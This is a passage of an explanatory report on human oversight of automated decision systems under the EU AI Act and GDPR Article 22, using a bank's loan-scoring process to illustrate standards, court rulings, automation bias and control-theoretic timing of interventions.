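The provider must enable these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", which seems to let a bank divide them among its staff. For example, an ordinary officer could overturn rejections, while only the supervisor on duty could halt the system. The words "in any particular situation" are stricter. Software that let officers overturn rejections only for loans below €10,000 would probably fall short, because nobody could help a wrongly rejected applicant who wanted a larger loan.

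None of the five abilities requires a person to confirm a decision before it takes effect. The bank's human-on-the-loop approach can therefore satisfy Article 14 if its staff can in practice monitor the automatic decisions, reverse them and stop the system. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) separately governs whether the bank may reject people without human involvement.

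### Two people for remote biometric identification

Article 14(5) requires confirmation in advance only for remote biometric identification. These systems identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing features such as their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

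Suppose a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans. If the law allows the cameras at all, a guard could turn the visitor away only after two trained employees had separately compared the images and agreed that they match. The second employee could not simply sign off on the first one's decision. A bank would not need two reviewers to compare an applicant's face with her passport photo, because that comparison confirms a claimed identity rather than searching for an unknown one.

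The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the double check is disproportionate under EU or national law. The exception is presumably there for speed, since a police officer with a suspect in view may have no second reviewer at hand. But a false match can lead to an arrest or a refused entry, so the exception can remove the second check where a mistake does the most damage. The rest of Article 14 still applies.

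### What the bank must do

Article 26(2) requires deployers, such as the bank, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Even a well-designed system is of little use if the wrong people oversee it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) quotes and analyses this provision.

Each of these requirements rules out an arrangement that might look adequate on paper. An officer who cannot explain what the score means lacks competence or training, and one who needs the head of department's signature every time they overturn a rejection lacks authority. Support includes, at a minimum, enough time. If 1,000 applications arrive every week, the 150 that go to staff take 50 hours, so a bank that assigns only one officer to them has not provided enough time. The Polish job centres described earlier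 would have fallen short on training and support.

Article 26 contains other duties that support oversight. The bank has to:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions;
- make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system's operation, and inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use if it has reason to believe that the system presents a risk;
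- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise;
- inform applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make the decision or help with it.

The last duty only partly helps the 250 rejected applicants, since someone who learns that the bank uses AI still may not know whether an employee read the file. A financial institution fulfils the duty to monitor the system by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law, so it does not need a second monitoring procedure for the AI Act.

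The general duty to train staff is weaker. From February 2025, Article 4 required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, now requires them only to take measures that support this knowledge, without having to guarantee a particular level for any individual. The amendment does not change Article 26, so the standard for overseers stays the same. A bank could offer its marketing staff an optional online course, but the officers who oversee the loan system must still have the necessary competence.

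### When the duties begin

The Omnibus, dated 8 July 2026, leaves the wording of Article 14 unchanged as well, but postpones both articles. For the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, the requirements apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI in regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Parliament and Council justify the delay mainly on the grounds that the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities are behind schedule.

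The Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before these dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A system counts as on the market once the first unit of its type and model has lawfully been placed there. If a vendor sold its loan system to one bank in November 2027, it could sell the same system to other banks in 2029 without meeting Article 14, as long as the design stayed the same. This gives vendors a reason to release products before the deadline and to avoid improving them afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A welfare office would therefore eventually have to arrange the oversight that a private lender with an equally old system could do without.

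The amendment could also change what Article 14 requires of some regulated products. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where it will limit individual requirements of the Act because product law already gives equivalent or better protection. The amendment also removes machinery almost entirely from the Act's direct application, and the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Neither change affects the bank, since both concern products, not the uses in Annex III.

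### Standards for human oversight

Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but contains no test of effectiveness. Harmonised standards should supply the details. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, then publishes a reference to each finished standard in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a system that conforms to the standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Following a standard is voluntary, so a vendor may prove in some other way that people can oversee its loan system effectively, but it then has to choose the evidence itself, and a supervisor may find that evidence insufficient.

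Work on the harmonised standards is far behind schedule. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), an overview last updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and expected them by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management for AI providers, came out in October 2026. The others, including the one on human oversight, were still under development.

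The standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3, where "pr" marks a draft. At the end of 2025, AESIA still listed oversight with logging and transparency in part 1 of the series, so it has since moved to its own part. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for any sector, mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The software company that sells the loan system would therefore be its main reader.

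DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, lists three kinds of measure in its table of contents: retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. If these terms have their ordinary meanings, the bank could use all three. An analyst could review last month's rejections, an alarm could sound when rejections of nurses double, and a supervisor could follow decisions as the system makes them.

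Under risk management, the headings include the reaction timeframe, overload and conflict, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. These are practical problems for any lender. A supervisor has several hours to stop a rejection letter that goes out overnight. If the same bank used AI to block suspicious card payments, the system would decide within a second, before anyone could look at the decision, so people could only set limits beforehand or correct mistakes later.

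Other headings correspond closely to Article 14. They cover disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, moving the system into a safe state, and measures that the deployer implements. Automation bias has one entry on awareness and another on testing, although Article 14 mentions only awareness. For remote biometric identification, the draft has entries on preventing unreviewed outputs and on keeping reviewers independent. How strict the standard is will depend on the requirements under these headings, which may still change.

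DIN published the draft standard prEN 18229-3 on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October. Two weeks later, the Parliament's research service still counted it as unfinished, along with every other standard except the one on quality management. Nobody can rely on prEN 18229-3 for the presumption of compliance until its reference appears in the Official Journal.

ISO/IEC is also preparing an international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). It has reached the draft international standard stage, with comments open until 16 February 2026. The finished standard will not by itself give a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, but a bank that operates inside and outside the EU might still find it useful as a common basis for its procedures.

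### Spain's interim guide

AESIA offers a guide to Article 14 for providers and deployers who want to begin before the standards are ready. The guide was developed from a Spanish trial programme for AI systems. It is not binding, and the edition revised on 10 December 2025 predates the Omnibus. Its advice is more concrete than the Act's requirements, and it uses an insulin pump and a system that grants aid to families as examples throughout.

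AESIA goes further than the Act on autonomy. For high-risk uses, it usually recommends human in the loop, where a person validates each action before it takes effect. In the aid example, the system proposes an amount, and an official checks the family's circumstances and decides. AESIA does not particularly recommend human on the loop, because an automatic decision may harm people's fundamental rights in ways that are hard to reverse.

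The bank's 250 automatic rejections go against this advice. The bank could reply that Article 14 requires only proportionate measures and that its officers can reverse a rejection. But a reversal may come too late for the applicant, which is AESIA's concern. Having an officer decide every case that might be rejected would address much of this concern. The automatic approvals would still fall short of the recommendation, and a wrongly approved borrower can also suffer.

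To counter automation bias, AESIA proposes a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training. The vendor might plant ten wrong scores among 100 test files. If an officer accepted seven of the wrong scores, the bank would know that a warning about over-reliance had not been enough. AESIA allows this only in test environments, since a planted error in live operation could harm a real applicant. The restriction is sensible, but officers who know they are being tested may check more carefully than they would in their normal work.

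Under the guide, the system should also record both the action it proposed or carried out and the one the responsible person finally took. With these records, the bank could see how often each officer disagrees with the score. Families whose aid applications the system refuses should learn why and what would have to change for them to succeed. The guide calls for a way to switch the system off immediately and recommends a plan for continuing the work without it.

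### Is awareness of automation bias enough?

Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that the Act treats automation bias correctly. To their knowledge, Article 14 is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias, and the legislative history does not explain why lawmakers chose only this one. An officer with automation bias confirms a bad rejection. People can also have the opposite bias, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. It may lead an officer to overturn a sound rejection.

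A vendor that fears a fine may design its screens to make loan officers doubt every score. The bank then loses money when officers approve loans they should have refused, and applicants suffer if an officer distrusts a correct approval. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted such errors because they preferred human mistakes to shifting decision-making power to machines.

The word "aware" is a further weakness. An officer can know about the bias and still follow the score, yet a provider might think a pop-up message about over-reliance fulfils its duty. Some useful measures, such as giving officers fewer files, don't raise awareness at all. Laux and Ruschemeier reject the minimal reading because Article 14 demands effective oversight. A provider should therefore have to find out whether its measures work. This is a good argument, but no court has confirmed it yet, and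 a vendor looking for the cheapest way to comply can cite the literal wording.

The division of responsibility for automation bias is harder to defend. Psychologists link the bias to interface design, which the provider controls, but also to tiredness, workload, training and the working environment, which the deployer influences more. Article 14 nevertheless makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, and Article 26(2) does not mention it. Even if a vendor designs an excellent interface, the bank could still overload its officers by giving each of them 60 files a day. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the competence, training and support required by Article 26(2) should include measures against automation bias, though they call this reading only possible and plausible.

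The best reply to this criticism is Article 14(3), under which the provider may also have to identify measures for the deployer to carry out. If a vendor's tests showed that officers began to miss errors after 25 files, the vendor could put that limit in the instructions for use, which Article 26 obliges the bank to follow. The Act would then limit the bank's workload indirectly. But this works only if the vendor tests for such effects and is willing to publish a limit that makes its product look expensive to run. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they implement the provider's measures. The gap is therefore smaller than the wording on awareness suggests, but the deployer, which sets the workload, still has no explicit duty to counter the bias.

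Enforcement would be difficult even if the duty were clearer. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single wrongly confirmed rejection does not prove bias, because attentive officers can make mistakes too. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of oversight and the records. If time stamps showed that an officer had confirmed 40 rejections in ten minutes, an expert could reasonably doubt that she had read the files.

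A court may also not know which decision would have been right. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system that selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. If the provider requires at least 80% for fairness, the result counts as unfair, though selecting one more woman would have met the threshold. The employer may still judge the selection fair, and a court applying EU discrimination law would consider the context and not be bound by the provider's threshold. This makes it hard to prove that an overseer who accepted the result was biased.

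Laux and Ruschemeier want harmonised standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, cover other biases, and hold both providers and deployers responsible. In 2025 they thought the Act was unlikely to be amended. It was amended a year later, but Article 14 did not change, so their case for using the standards still holds. The entries in prEN 18229-3 on testing for automation bias and on deployers' measures partly match what they proposed, although the draft is mainly for providers.

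Some systems can escape the high-risk category under Article 6(3). A provider may claim that its system only supports a person's decision, when in practice the person follows the system. Article 14's human oversight requirements then don't apply, because they cover only high-risk systems. The European Commission's draft guidelines narrow this gap. Under the guidelines, a specific recommendation on a case does not count as mere preparation. For systems that compare finished decisions with earlier ones, the guidelines call for a meaningful human review before anyone changes a decision. The provider still assesses its own system. It must document the assessment, register the system and show the authorities its reasons if they ask, but it does not need their approval before selling the system.

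## When data protection law treats a decision as automated

The AI Act allows the bank to reject 250 of every 1,000 applicants automatically, provided that its staff can monitor, reverse and stop these decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data since 2018, is stricter. It generally forbids organisations from making important decisions about people by computer alone. It applies to any technology, so a fixed rule that rejects everyone who earns less than €1,500 a month can fall under it, just as a machine-learning model can.

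### The ban and its exceptions

Article 22(1) of the GDPR covers a decision if it is based solely on automated processing of personal data and has legal effects for the person, or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An automated choice of which advertisement to show a customer would usually have too small an effect to qualify.

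Article 22(1) reads like an individual right, but it operates as a general prohibition, as Levitina explains in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*. Rejected applicants therefore don't have to object first. The bank needs either a human review before the decision or one of three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
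- the person has explicitly consented;
- EU or national law authorises the decision.

None of these exceptions clearly covers the bank. Its officers could decide all 1,000 applications in about 333 hours, so it is hard to argue that automatic rejection is necessary for the contract and not just cheaper. Consent must be freely given, and an applicant who cannot get a loan without consenting has little choice, so the bank would also have to offer a decision by an officer. Whether the third exception applies depends on the country's law, which must contain its own suitable safeguards.

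If the bank relies on the contract or on consent, Article 22(3) entitles applicants to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. An applicant whose income fell during parental leave could ask for an officer, explain the drop and argue for a different result. The article doesn't specify whether a person or a machine must deal with the objection. Levitina argues that the final review of an automated decision cannot logically be another automated decision, so running the file through a second model would not be enough.

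The bank must also tell applicants that it decides automatically, and give them meaningful information about the logic and likely consequences of its decisions. Levitina points out that an organisation that adds a person to the process may claim that its decisions are no longer solely automated, and then tell people nothing. The strength of that claim depends largely on whether the person is really involved in the decisions.

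### A proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, in a package separate from the changes to the AI Act that became law in July 2026. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, reads the proposal as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would also allow an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would settle the argument about necessity in the bank's favour, and the 333 hours would no longer matter.

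The EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection authorities, and the EDPS replied that the changes needed clarification to be meaningful and legally sound (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). Both bodies want to keep the prohibition in principle, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, also seemed reluctant. In March, EDRi welcomed a Council draft that appeared to drop the new structure of Article 22 (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026).

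The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament had not adopted one, and talks could not start until it did, as Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. In early December 2026, Article 22 therefore still applied in its original form.

### When a score is already a decision

Many lenders buy credit scores from other companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay and passes the result to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. The agency described its method in outline but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision to refuse the loan.

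The EU's Court of Justice disagreed on 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21). As Baum and Laux note, it held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract. The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation. But the bank doesn't know how the credit agency calculated the score, and the agency would not have to explain it to her.

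The judgment sets no numerical limit for "draws strongly". According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. If officers refused 98 of 100 applicants with low scores, an agency could hardly call its score mere advice, but the case would be less clear if they refused 60. Even a high rate of agreement is not conclusive, because the officers may have studied each file and found that the score was right. In that case, their notes should contain reasons other than the score.

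The bank in the example calculates its own score, so the gap between two companies does not arise. The judgment is still a warning to the bank, because the Court considered what determined the outcome as well as who formally acted last.

A second judgment, on 27 February 2025, concerned the explanation that people can demand (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer could require an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not meet this requirement, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result could. A bank, for example, might tell an applicant that she would have passed the cut-off if her monthly debt payments had been €200 lower. She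 could then check whether the bank had counted a debt she had already repaid. A company that invokes trade secrets must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

### What makes human involvement real

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated Uber's deactivations of several drivers' accounts as automated decisions. Uber had deactivated the accounts after its software found signs of fraud, and it maintained that employees had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court considered the human involvement little more than symbolic. A bank in the same position would need records of what its officers contributed, since having a review team would not be enough.

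The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), gives practical advice on this question in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document. The document quotes European guidelines under which organisations cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The EDPS discusses similar issues in its 2025 report on human oversight, and in May 2026 it published *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, a self-assessment tool for EU institutions. None of the three documents offers a formal test of compliance, but they largely agree that a reviewer needs information, time, competence, authority and the freedom to disagree.

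**Information.** Reviewers should be able to consider everything relevant to the decision, which may include facts the algorithm never received. The AP gives the example of a misplaced comma that makes an ordinary amount look like a sign of fraud. A person would quickly recognise the typing error. If the bank's officers saw only the score and the figures behind it, the decision could still count as solely automated. However, too much data overwhelms people, and the EDPS advises hiding sensitive data that the reviewer doesn't need. For example, an officer may need to know about an applicant's parental leave but not their religion.

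Presentation matters too. The AP warns that a red risk score can suggest fraud where there is none.

The AP sets no minimum review time, because a simple check takes less time than a difficult judgement. It is wary of daily targets. The EDPS checklist instead includes limiting the workload for each shift and giving reviewers no other tasks during oversight. At 20 minutes a file, an officer working eight hours without breaks could review at most 24 files.

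To be competent, a reviewer should know enough to make the decision and understand in general how the algorithm reaches its result. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) accepts that one person may not have both kinds of knowledge, and suggests a team. For example, a loan officer could judge the applicant's finances while a colleague who knows the model explains why a change of employer affected the result so much.

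A reviewer with formal authority to overrule the system may still be unable to do so in practice. In one of the AP's examples, a manager receives an alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that the system has linked it to the wrong person, but has never learned how to correct the entry. The EDPS wants the reviewer's task description to include the power to override the system.

**Freedom to disagree.** Reviewers who are able to override a system may be afraid to do so. A loan officer who overturns a rejection is held responsible for the loss if the borrower defaults, while one who follows the score can blame the model. The AP warns that fear of punishment discourages people from challenging an algorithm. Targets can have the same effect. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a system compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax data and generated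 debt notices. Staff could in theory override the notices, but according to the EDPS, management rewarded the number issued over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review.

A serious failure in any one of these areas can make the rest worthless. For example, even an experienced officer with full authority cannot do much in 20 seconds.

### Twelve false assumptions

The EDPS report attributes much ineffective oversight to twelve assumptions that organisations make about the technology, how people interact with it and how people behave. The table lists each assumption with an example of how it could mislead the bank.

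| Subject | False assumption | What could happen at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | The system will operate only in the conditions it was designed for | A model trained on regular salaries scores a freelancer |
| Technology | It will hand unusual cases to a person | The freelancer gets a clear low score, so no officer sees the file |
| Interaction | Automation does not influence human judgement | An officer sees the low score and looks for reasons to reject |
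| Interaction | A decision is not automated if a person supervises | Officers accept every score, and the bank calls the decisions human |
| Interaction | Operators have the authority to decide | Officers may comment on a rejection but not change it |
| Interaction | People and machines work better together | Officers delay sound decisions and miss unsound ones |
| Interaction | Operators have suitable means to override the system | Reversing a rejection requires a call to the IT department |
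| Interaction | Transparency and explanations improve oversight | A neat list of reasons makes a wrong score convincing |
| Interaction | Oversight can make up for the system's shortcomings | The bank launches a poor model and expects officers to catch its errors |
| Behaviour | Operators know what to do | Nobody has told officers when to overturn a rejection |
| Behaviour | Operators are able to do it | An alarm reaches an officer who has not read an ordinary file for months |
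| Behaviour | Operators have fitting intentions | Officers earn a bonus for each file they close |

These assumptions are sometimes right. Explanations, for instance, can help a reviewer, and the EDPS recommends them elsewhere in the same report, but it is a mistake to take that benefit for granted.

The assumption about unusual cases is especially dangerous for the bank because the bank relies on it to divide work between the system and its officers. Officers see only the files the system refers to them, so a case that the model confidently misjudges ends up among the 850.

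The assumption about supervised decisions bears most directly on the legal question. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS proposes presuming that the process is automated, so that the organisation applies effective oversight as if the system were acting alone. This is good-practice advice and does not change Article 22, but a bank that followed it would be better prepared if a court examined whether the employee who signed a decision had actually made it.

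Under the checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly should also not go into production until its developers have dealt with the risks. If officers had to reverse 100 of the 250 automatic rejections, the bank would need a better model more urgently than more officers.

### Taking part in a decision or correcting it

Baum and Laux apply their distinction between people in the loop and people on the loop to the two laws. The wording of Article 22 concerns whether a person was part of the decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act concerns whether a person can effectively oversee the system. Because even a routine signature makes someone part of a decision, they conclude that well-organised supervision may protect people better than the participation Article 22 seems to demand.

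Suppose 20 of the bank's 250 rejections are wrong, and 12 of those 20 concern nurses on temporary contracts. An officer who signs each letter after 20 seconds might catch one mistake. A supervisor who takes no part in the ordinary decisions could do more good by noticing the sudden rise in rejected nurses, holding back their letters and finding all 12 mistakes.

Supervision compares less favourably if the officers review each rejection properly. With 20 minutes per rejection, or about 83 hours in total, they might find most of the 20 mistakes, including the eight that the supervisor missed, which form no pattern. The example therefore supports only the claim that a good supervisor is better than a reviewer who doesn't examine the cases.

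The legal contrast is also smaller than the wording suggests. The European guidelines require meaningful involvement, and the Amsterdam court rejected symbolic involvement, so an unread signature is unlikely to satisfy Article 22 in practice. Baum and Laux base their criticism on the article's wording, and they are right that it lacks an explicit duty to look for patterns across cases. Officers who read one file at a time may never notice that the system treats temporary contracts badly.

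Even when a bank supervises its system, an applicant may be rejected without anyone having considered her circumstances. Article 14 of the AI Act gives her no right to reach a person, but Article 22(3) of the GDPR does if the bank relies on a contract or consent. Neither law makes the other unnecessary, because the bank needs individual review to handle particular applicants' cases as well as supervision to find patterns across decisions.

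### Three versions of the loan process

The bank could handle its 250 likely rejections in three ways. It could send the letters automatically while a supervisor monitors the process, have an officer glance at each letter and sign it, or have an officer study each file and decide.

| Process | Article 22 of the GDPR | The AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic rejection with a supervisor | Solely automated; the bank needs an exception and the safeguards that go with it | Can comply if the supervisor can effectively monitor, reverse and stop the decisions |
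| Routine signature | Probably still solely automated, because the involvement is a token gesture | The signature alone is not effective oversight |
| Full review | Not solely automated if the officer has a real influence on the result | Still a high-risk system, so the oversight duties remain |

Automatic rejection takes the least staff time, but the bank must choose a legal exception to justify it, inform applicants and have officers ready to review objections. If 30 of the 250 asked for a review, the officers would need ten hours. Giving a supervisor time to veto rejections would probably not change the legal position, because no person contributes to a rejection that the supervisor lets pass.

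Having officers routinely sign decisions without reading the files is the worst choice for applicants. They may hear that an employee decided their case and conclude that they have no right to a human review. The bank pays for the officers' time and still risks a finding that it broke Article 22. It may still be tempted to do this because outsiders see only the signature until an authority or court asks for the records.

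If bank officers fully review each decision, the ban no longer applies, and the applicant loses the rights in Article 22(3) because a person has already considered the case. Article 86 of the AI Act will partly make up for this by giving people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain harmful decisions, including those where a person had the final say. If the bank bought its scores from an agency and its officers relied on them heavily, the agency could also fall under Article 22, as SCHUFA did.

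The 150 applications that already go to officers need the same scrutiny. If a single officer has to review 60 files in one working day, she has eight minutes for each, and her reviews may become routine signatures that no longer satisfy Article 22.

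## Observing a system and taking over in time

An officer with eight minutes for each file at least has the file in front of her. A supervisor responsible for the 850 automatic decisions has to notice that something is wrong, have a way to change it, and correct it before an applicant is harmed. Long before modern AI, engineers studied the first two problems in control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, circuits and other systems that change over time.

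### What an input can reach and an output can reveal

*Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) describes a system by its state, the least information about its past needed to predict how that past will affect its future. For a moving particle, the state is its position and momentum. In today's notation, the state x is a list of n numbers that changes at the rate Ax + Bu. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes how the controller's input u changes it. An observer measures the output, y = Cx.

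A system is controllable if suitable inputs can move it from any state to any other in a finite time. It is observable if someone who knows the inputs and watches the output for a while can work out the state. Kalman gives a test for each property:

- **Controllability.** Write the columns of B, AB, A²B and so on, up to Aⁿ⁻¹B, side by side. They are the directions in which the input can push the state, either directly or by spreading from one part of the system to another. The system is controllable if n of these columns are independent, meaning that no column is a sum of multiples of the others. The number of independent columns is the rank.
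- **Observability.** Stack the rows of C, CA, CA² and so on, up to CAⁿ⁻¹. The system is observable if n of these rows are independent.

Take two queues. The first, x₁, is the number of files waiting for the bank's loan officers, who clear them at a daily rate of half the queue. The second, x₂, is the number of complaints about the bank waiting at an outside ombudsman, who clears them at a daily rate of a fifth. The bank's supervisor can add files to the officers' queue or take them away, but has no influence on the ombudsman:

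dx₁/dt = −0.5x₁ + u

dx₂/dt = −0.2x₂

Here B is the column (1, 0) and AB is the column (−0.5, 0). The second column is −0.5 times the first, so the rank is 1. The system would need a rank of 2 to be controllable, but the input reaches only the officers' queue.

The supervisor may still be able to work out the length of both queues. Suppose the screen shows only the total number of waiting cases. Then C is the row (1, 1) and CA is (−0.5, −0.2). These rows are independent, so the system is observable. If the total is 100 and is falling by 35 a day with no input, each queue must contain 50 cases, because that is the only split for which half of the officers' queue and a fifth of the complaints queue add up to 35. If the screen showed only the officers' queue, the rows would be (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0), which are dependent, and the supervisor could not work out the number of complaints.

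Part of a system can have one of these properties without the other. In an electrical circuit that Kalman analyses, the voltage can change one part of the state that cannot be inferred from the measured current, while another part can be inferred from the current but not changed by the voltage. He also proves that the relation between inputs and outputs determines only the part of a linear system that is both controllable and observable. An auditor who only feeds in test cases and records the results could therefore miss the rest.

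A system that passes the controllability test may still be impractical to control. The test does not limit the size of the input, and an input that brings the system to a desired state may be unable to keep it there.

### Why the tests seldom work for learned models

Both tests require a linear system whose matrices are known. Generative models, which produce text or images, are nonlinear and have a huge number of internal variables, and nobody has a usable equation for their behaviour. *Control-Theoretic View of Neural ODEs* (2026) applies a rank test to neural networks written as differential equations, by approximating the network with a linear system along one trajectory. The result indicates what small inputs can do near that trajectory but guarantees nothing elsewhere. According to the survey *When control meets large language models* (2026), some versions of Mamba, a type of language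 model built on state equations, are exceptions that enforce controllability and observability by design.

Researchers can instead use sampling to estimate what a model's users can achieve. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) treats a conversation as a control process. The user's prompts are the inputs, the model's reply is the state, and a measurable property of the reply, such as its length or formality, is the output. The researchers draw many prompts at random and record the resulting output values.

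Under their formula, the number of samples must be at least N and at least log(δ/N) / log(1 − p), where N is the number of possible classes of output, p is the smallest probability worth counting, and δ is the accepted risk of missing a class. For ten levels of formality, with p and δ both 5%, that comes to 104 samples. If a level never appears among them, then with 95% confidence the sampled kind of prompt produces it less than 5% of the time. The guarantee applies only to that kind of prompt, so it does not cover a user who finds an unusual wording.

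Cheng and colleagues found that the models they tested were rarely fully controllable, even on simple tasks, and that the results depended heavily on the model and the task. *Controllable AI* (2026) proposes certifying several related properties together as a next step. A user who can make a reply formal or make it short may still be unable to do both at once.

The bank's loan model raises a different problem because, as long as nobody retrains it, it scores each application without carrying any state over to the next. The bank has to control the process around the model: whether automatic decisions are running, which cut-offs apply and which letters are waiting to go out.

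### States and control points

ISO/IEC's technical specification on controllability, TS 8200, applies to whole processes of this kind. It keeps two ideas from control theory, observable states and transitions between them, but uses no rank test. A state is a stage of the system's operation. ISO/IEC recommends that every state be meaningful to the business, last long enough for people to test it, be visible to qualified staff, for example in logs, and have a defined way to enter it. "Automatic decisions on", "letters on hold" and "staff only" would meet these recommendations. A vague state such as "running a little strangely" would not, because nobody could tell when the system had entered it.

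A state is safe if it neither involves nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. All other states, including uncertain ones, are unsafe. If the bank cannot tell whether its hold on letters is working, it should therefore act as if letters were going out.

| Term | Meaning in TS 8200 | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Control point | A part of the system's interface where someone can apply a control | The switch that holds letters; the field for the cut-off |
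| Span of control | The control points available for a specific purpose | The supervisor's switch and list of letters, but not the cut-off |
| Engagement | A controller takes over a set of control points | The supervisor logs in for the shift and confirms |
| Disengagement | A controller releases them | The supervisor logs out |
| Cost of control | The resources that a control uses and its effects on the outside world | Staff hours, and later answers for applicants whose rejections were correct |
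| Out-of-control state | An unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions | The connection between the supervisor's screen and the mailing program has failed |

In a transfer of control, one party disengages and another engages. The transfer changes who can intervene but is not itself an intervention, so letters keep going out when the day supervisor hands over to a colleague. ISO/IEC calls for such transfers to take a reasonable amount of time and effort, with minimal interruption, and warns that the system or the person taking over can be left uncertain. For example, the day supervisor might log out at six, believing that a colleague has taken over, while the colleague is still waiting for a message. Requiring the colleague's confirmation before the log-out takes effect would prevent this. The designers of the transfer should remove, minimise or mitigate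 such uncertainty.

The table of contents also lists separate requirements for continuous learning systems, which keep training while in use. If the bank's model retrained every night, a cut-off that rejected 25% of applicants on Monday might reject 35% on Friday, even though nobody had changed the cut-off. The bank would have to treat the model version as part of the system's state and keep earlier versions so that it could restore one.

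### The timing condition

A visible state and a working control point are of no use to an applicant if the supervisor is too late. An intervention takes five steps, and together they must take no longer than the time until harm:

detect + understand + decide + act + take effect ≤ time until harm

Suppose the bank holds every rejection letter for 24 hours. One morning a faulty file conversion drops a digit from each salary in a batch, so that €3,200 becomes €320, and the system rejects the applicants. A checking program looks for implausible entries every six hours. For comparison, a car travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres a second, requests a takeover 240 metres before roadworks it cannot handle.

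*Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* calculates the time available to a car by subtracting a safety distance from the distance to the hazard and dividing the result by the speed. If 210 metres remain after subtracting a safety distance of 30 metres, a driver travelling at 30 metres per second has 210 / 30 = 7 seconds.

| Step | Rejected loan | Car |
|---|---|---|
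| Detect | Up to 6 hours until the next check | 1 second to notice the request |
| Understand | 3 hours to trace the error to the file conversion | 1.5 seconds to look up and recognise the roadworks |
| Decide | 1 hour | 0.5 seconds |
| Act | 30 minutes to mark the letters | 0.5 seconds to begin braking or steering |
| Take effect | Up to 1 hour until the mailing program reads the marks | 3 seconds to slow down or change lanes |
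| **Time needed** | **11.5 hours** | **6.5 seconds** |
| **Time until harm** | **24 hours** | **7 seconds** |

Both interventions succeed, but the driver has only half a second to spare. At 144 km/h, the car would cover the 210 metres in 5.25 seconds and the driver would be too late. A driver who needed two extra seconds to look up from a film would be too late even at the lower speed.

The bank seems to have plenty of time to intervene, but only on a working day. If the system rejects someone at five on Friday afternoon and the letter goes out 24 hours later, a supervisor who returns at eight on Monday is 39 hours too late to stop it. The bank could count the hold in working hours, but then everyone would wait longer. It also has to decide which harm sets the deadline. If a landlord reserves a flat for the applicant for three days, the hold uses up one of them.

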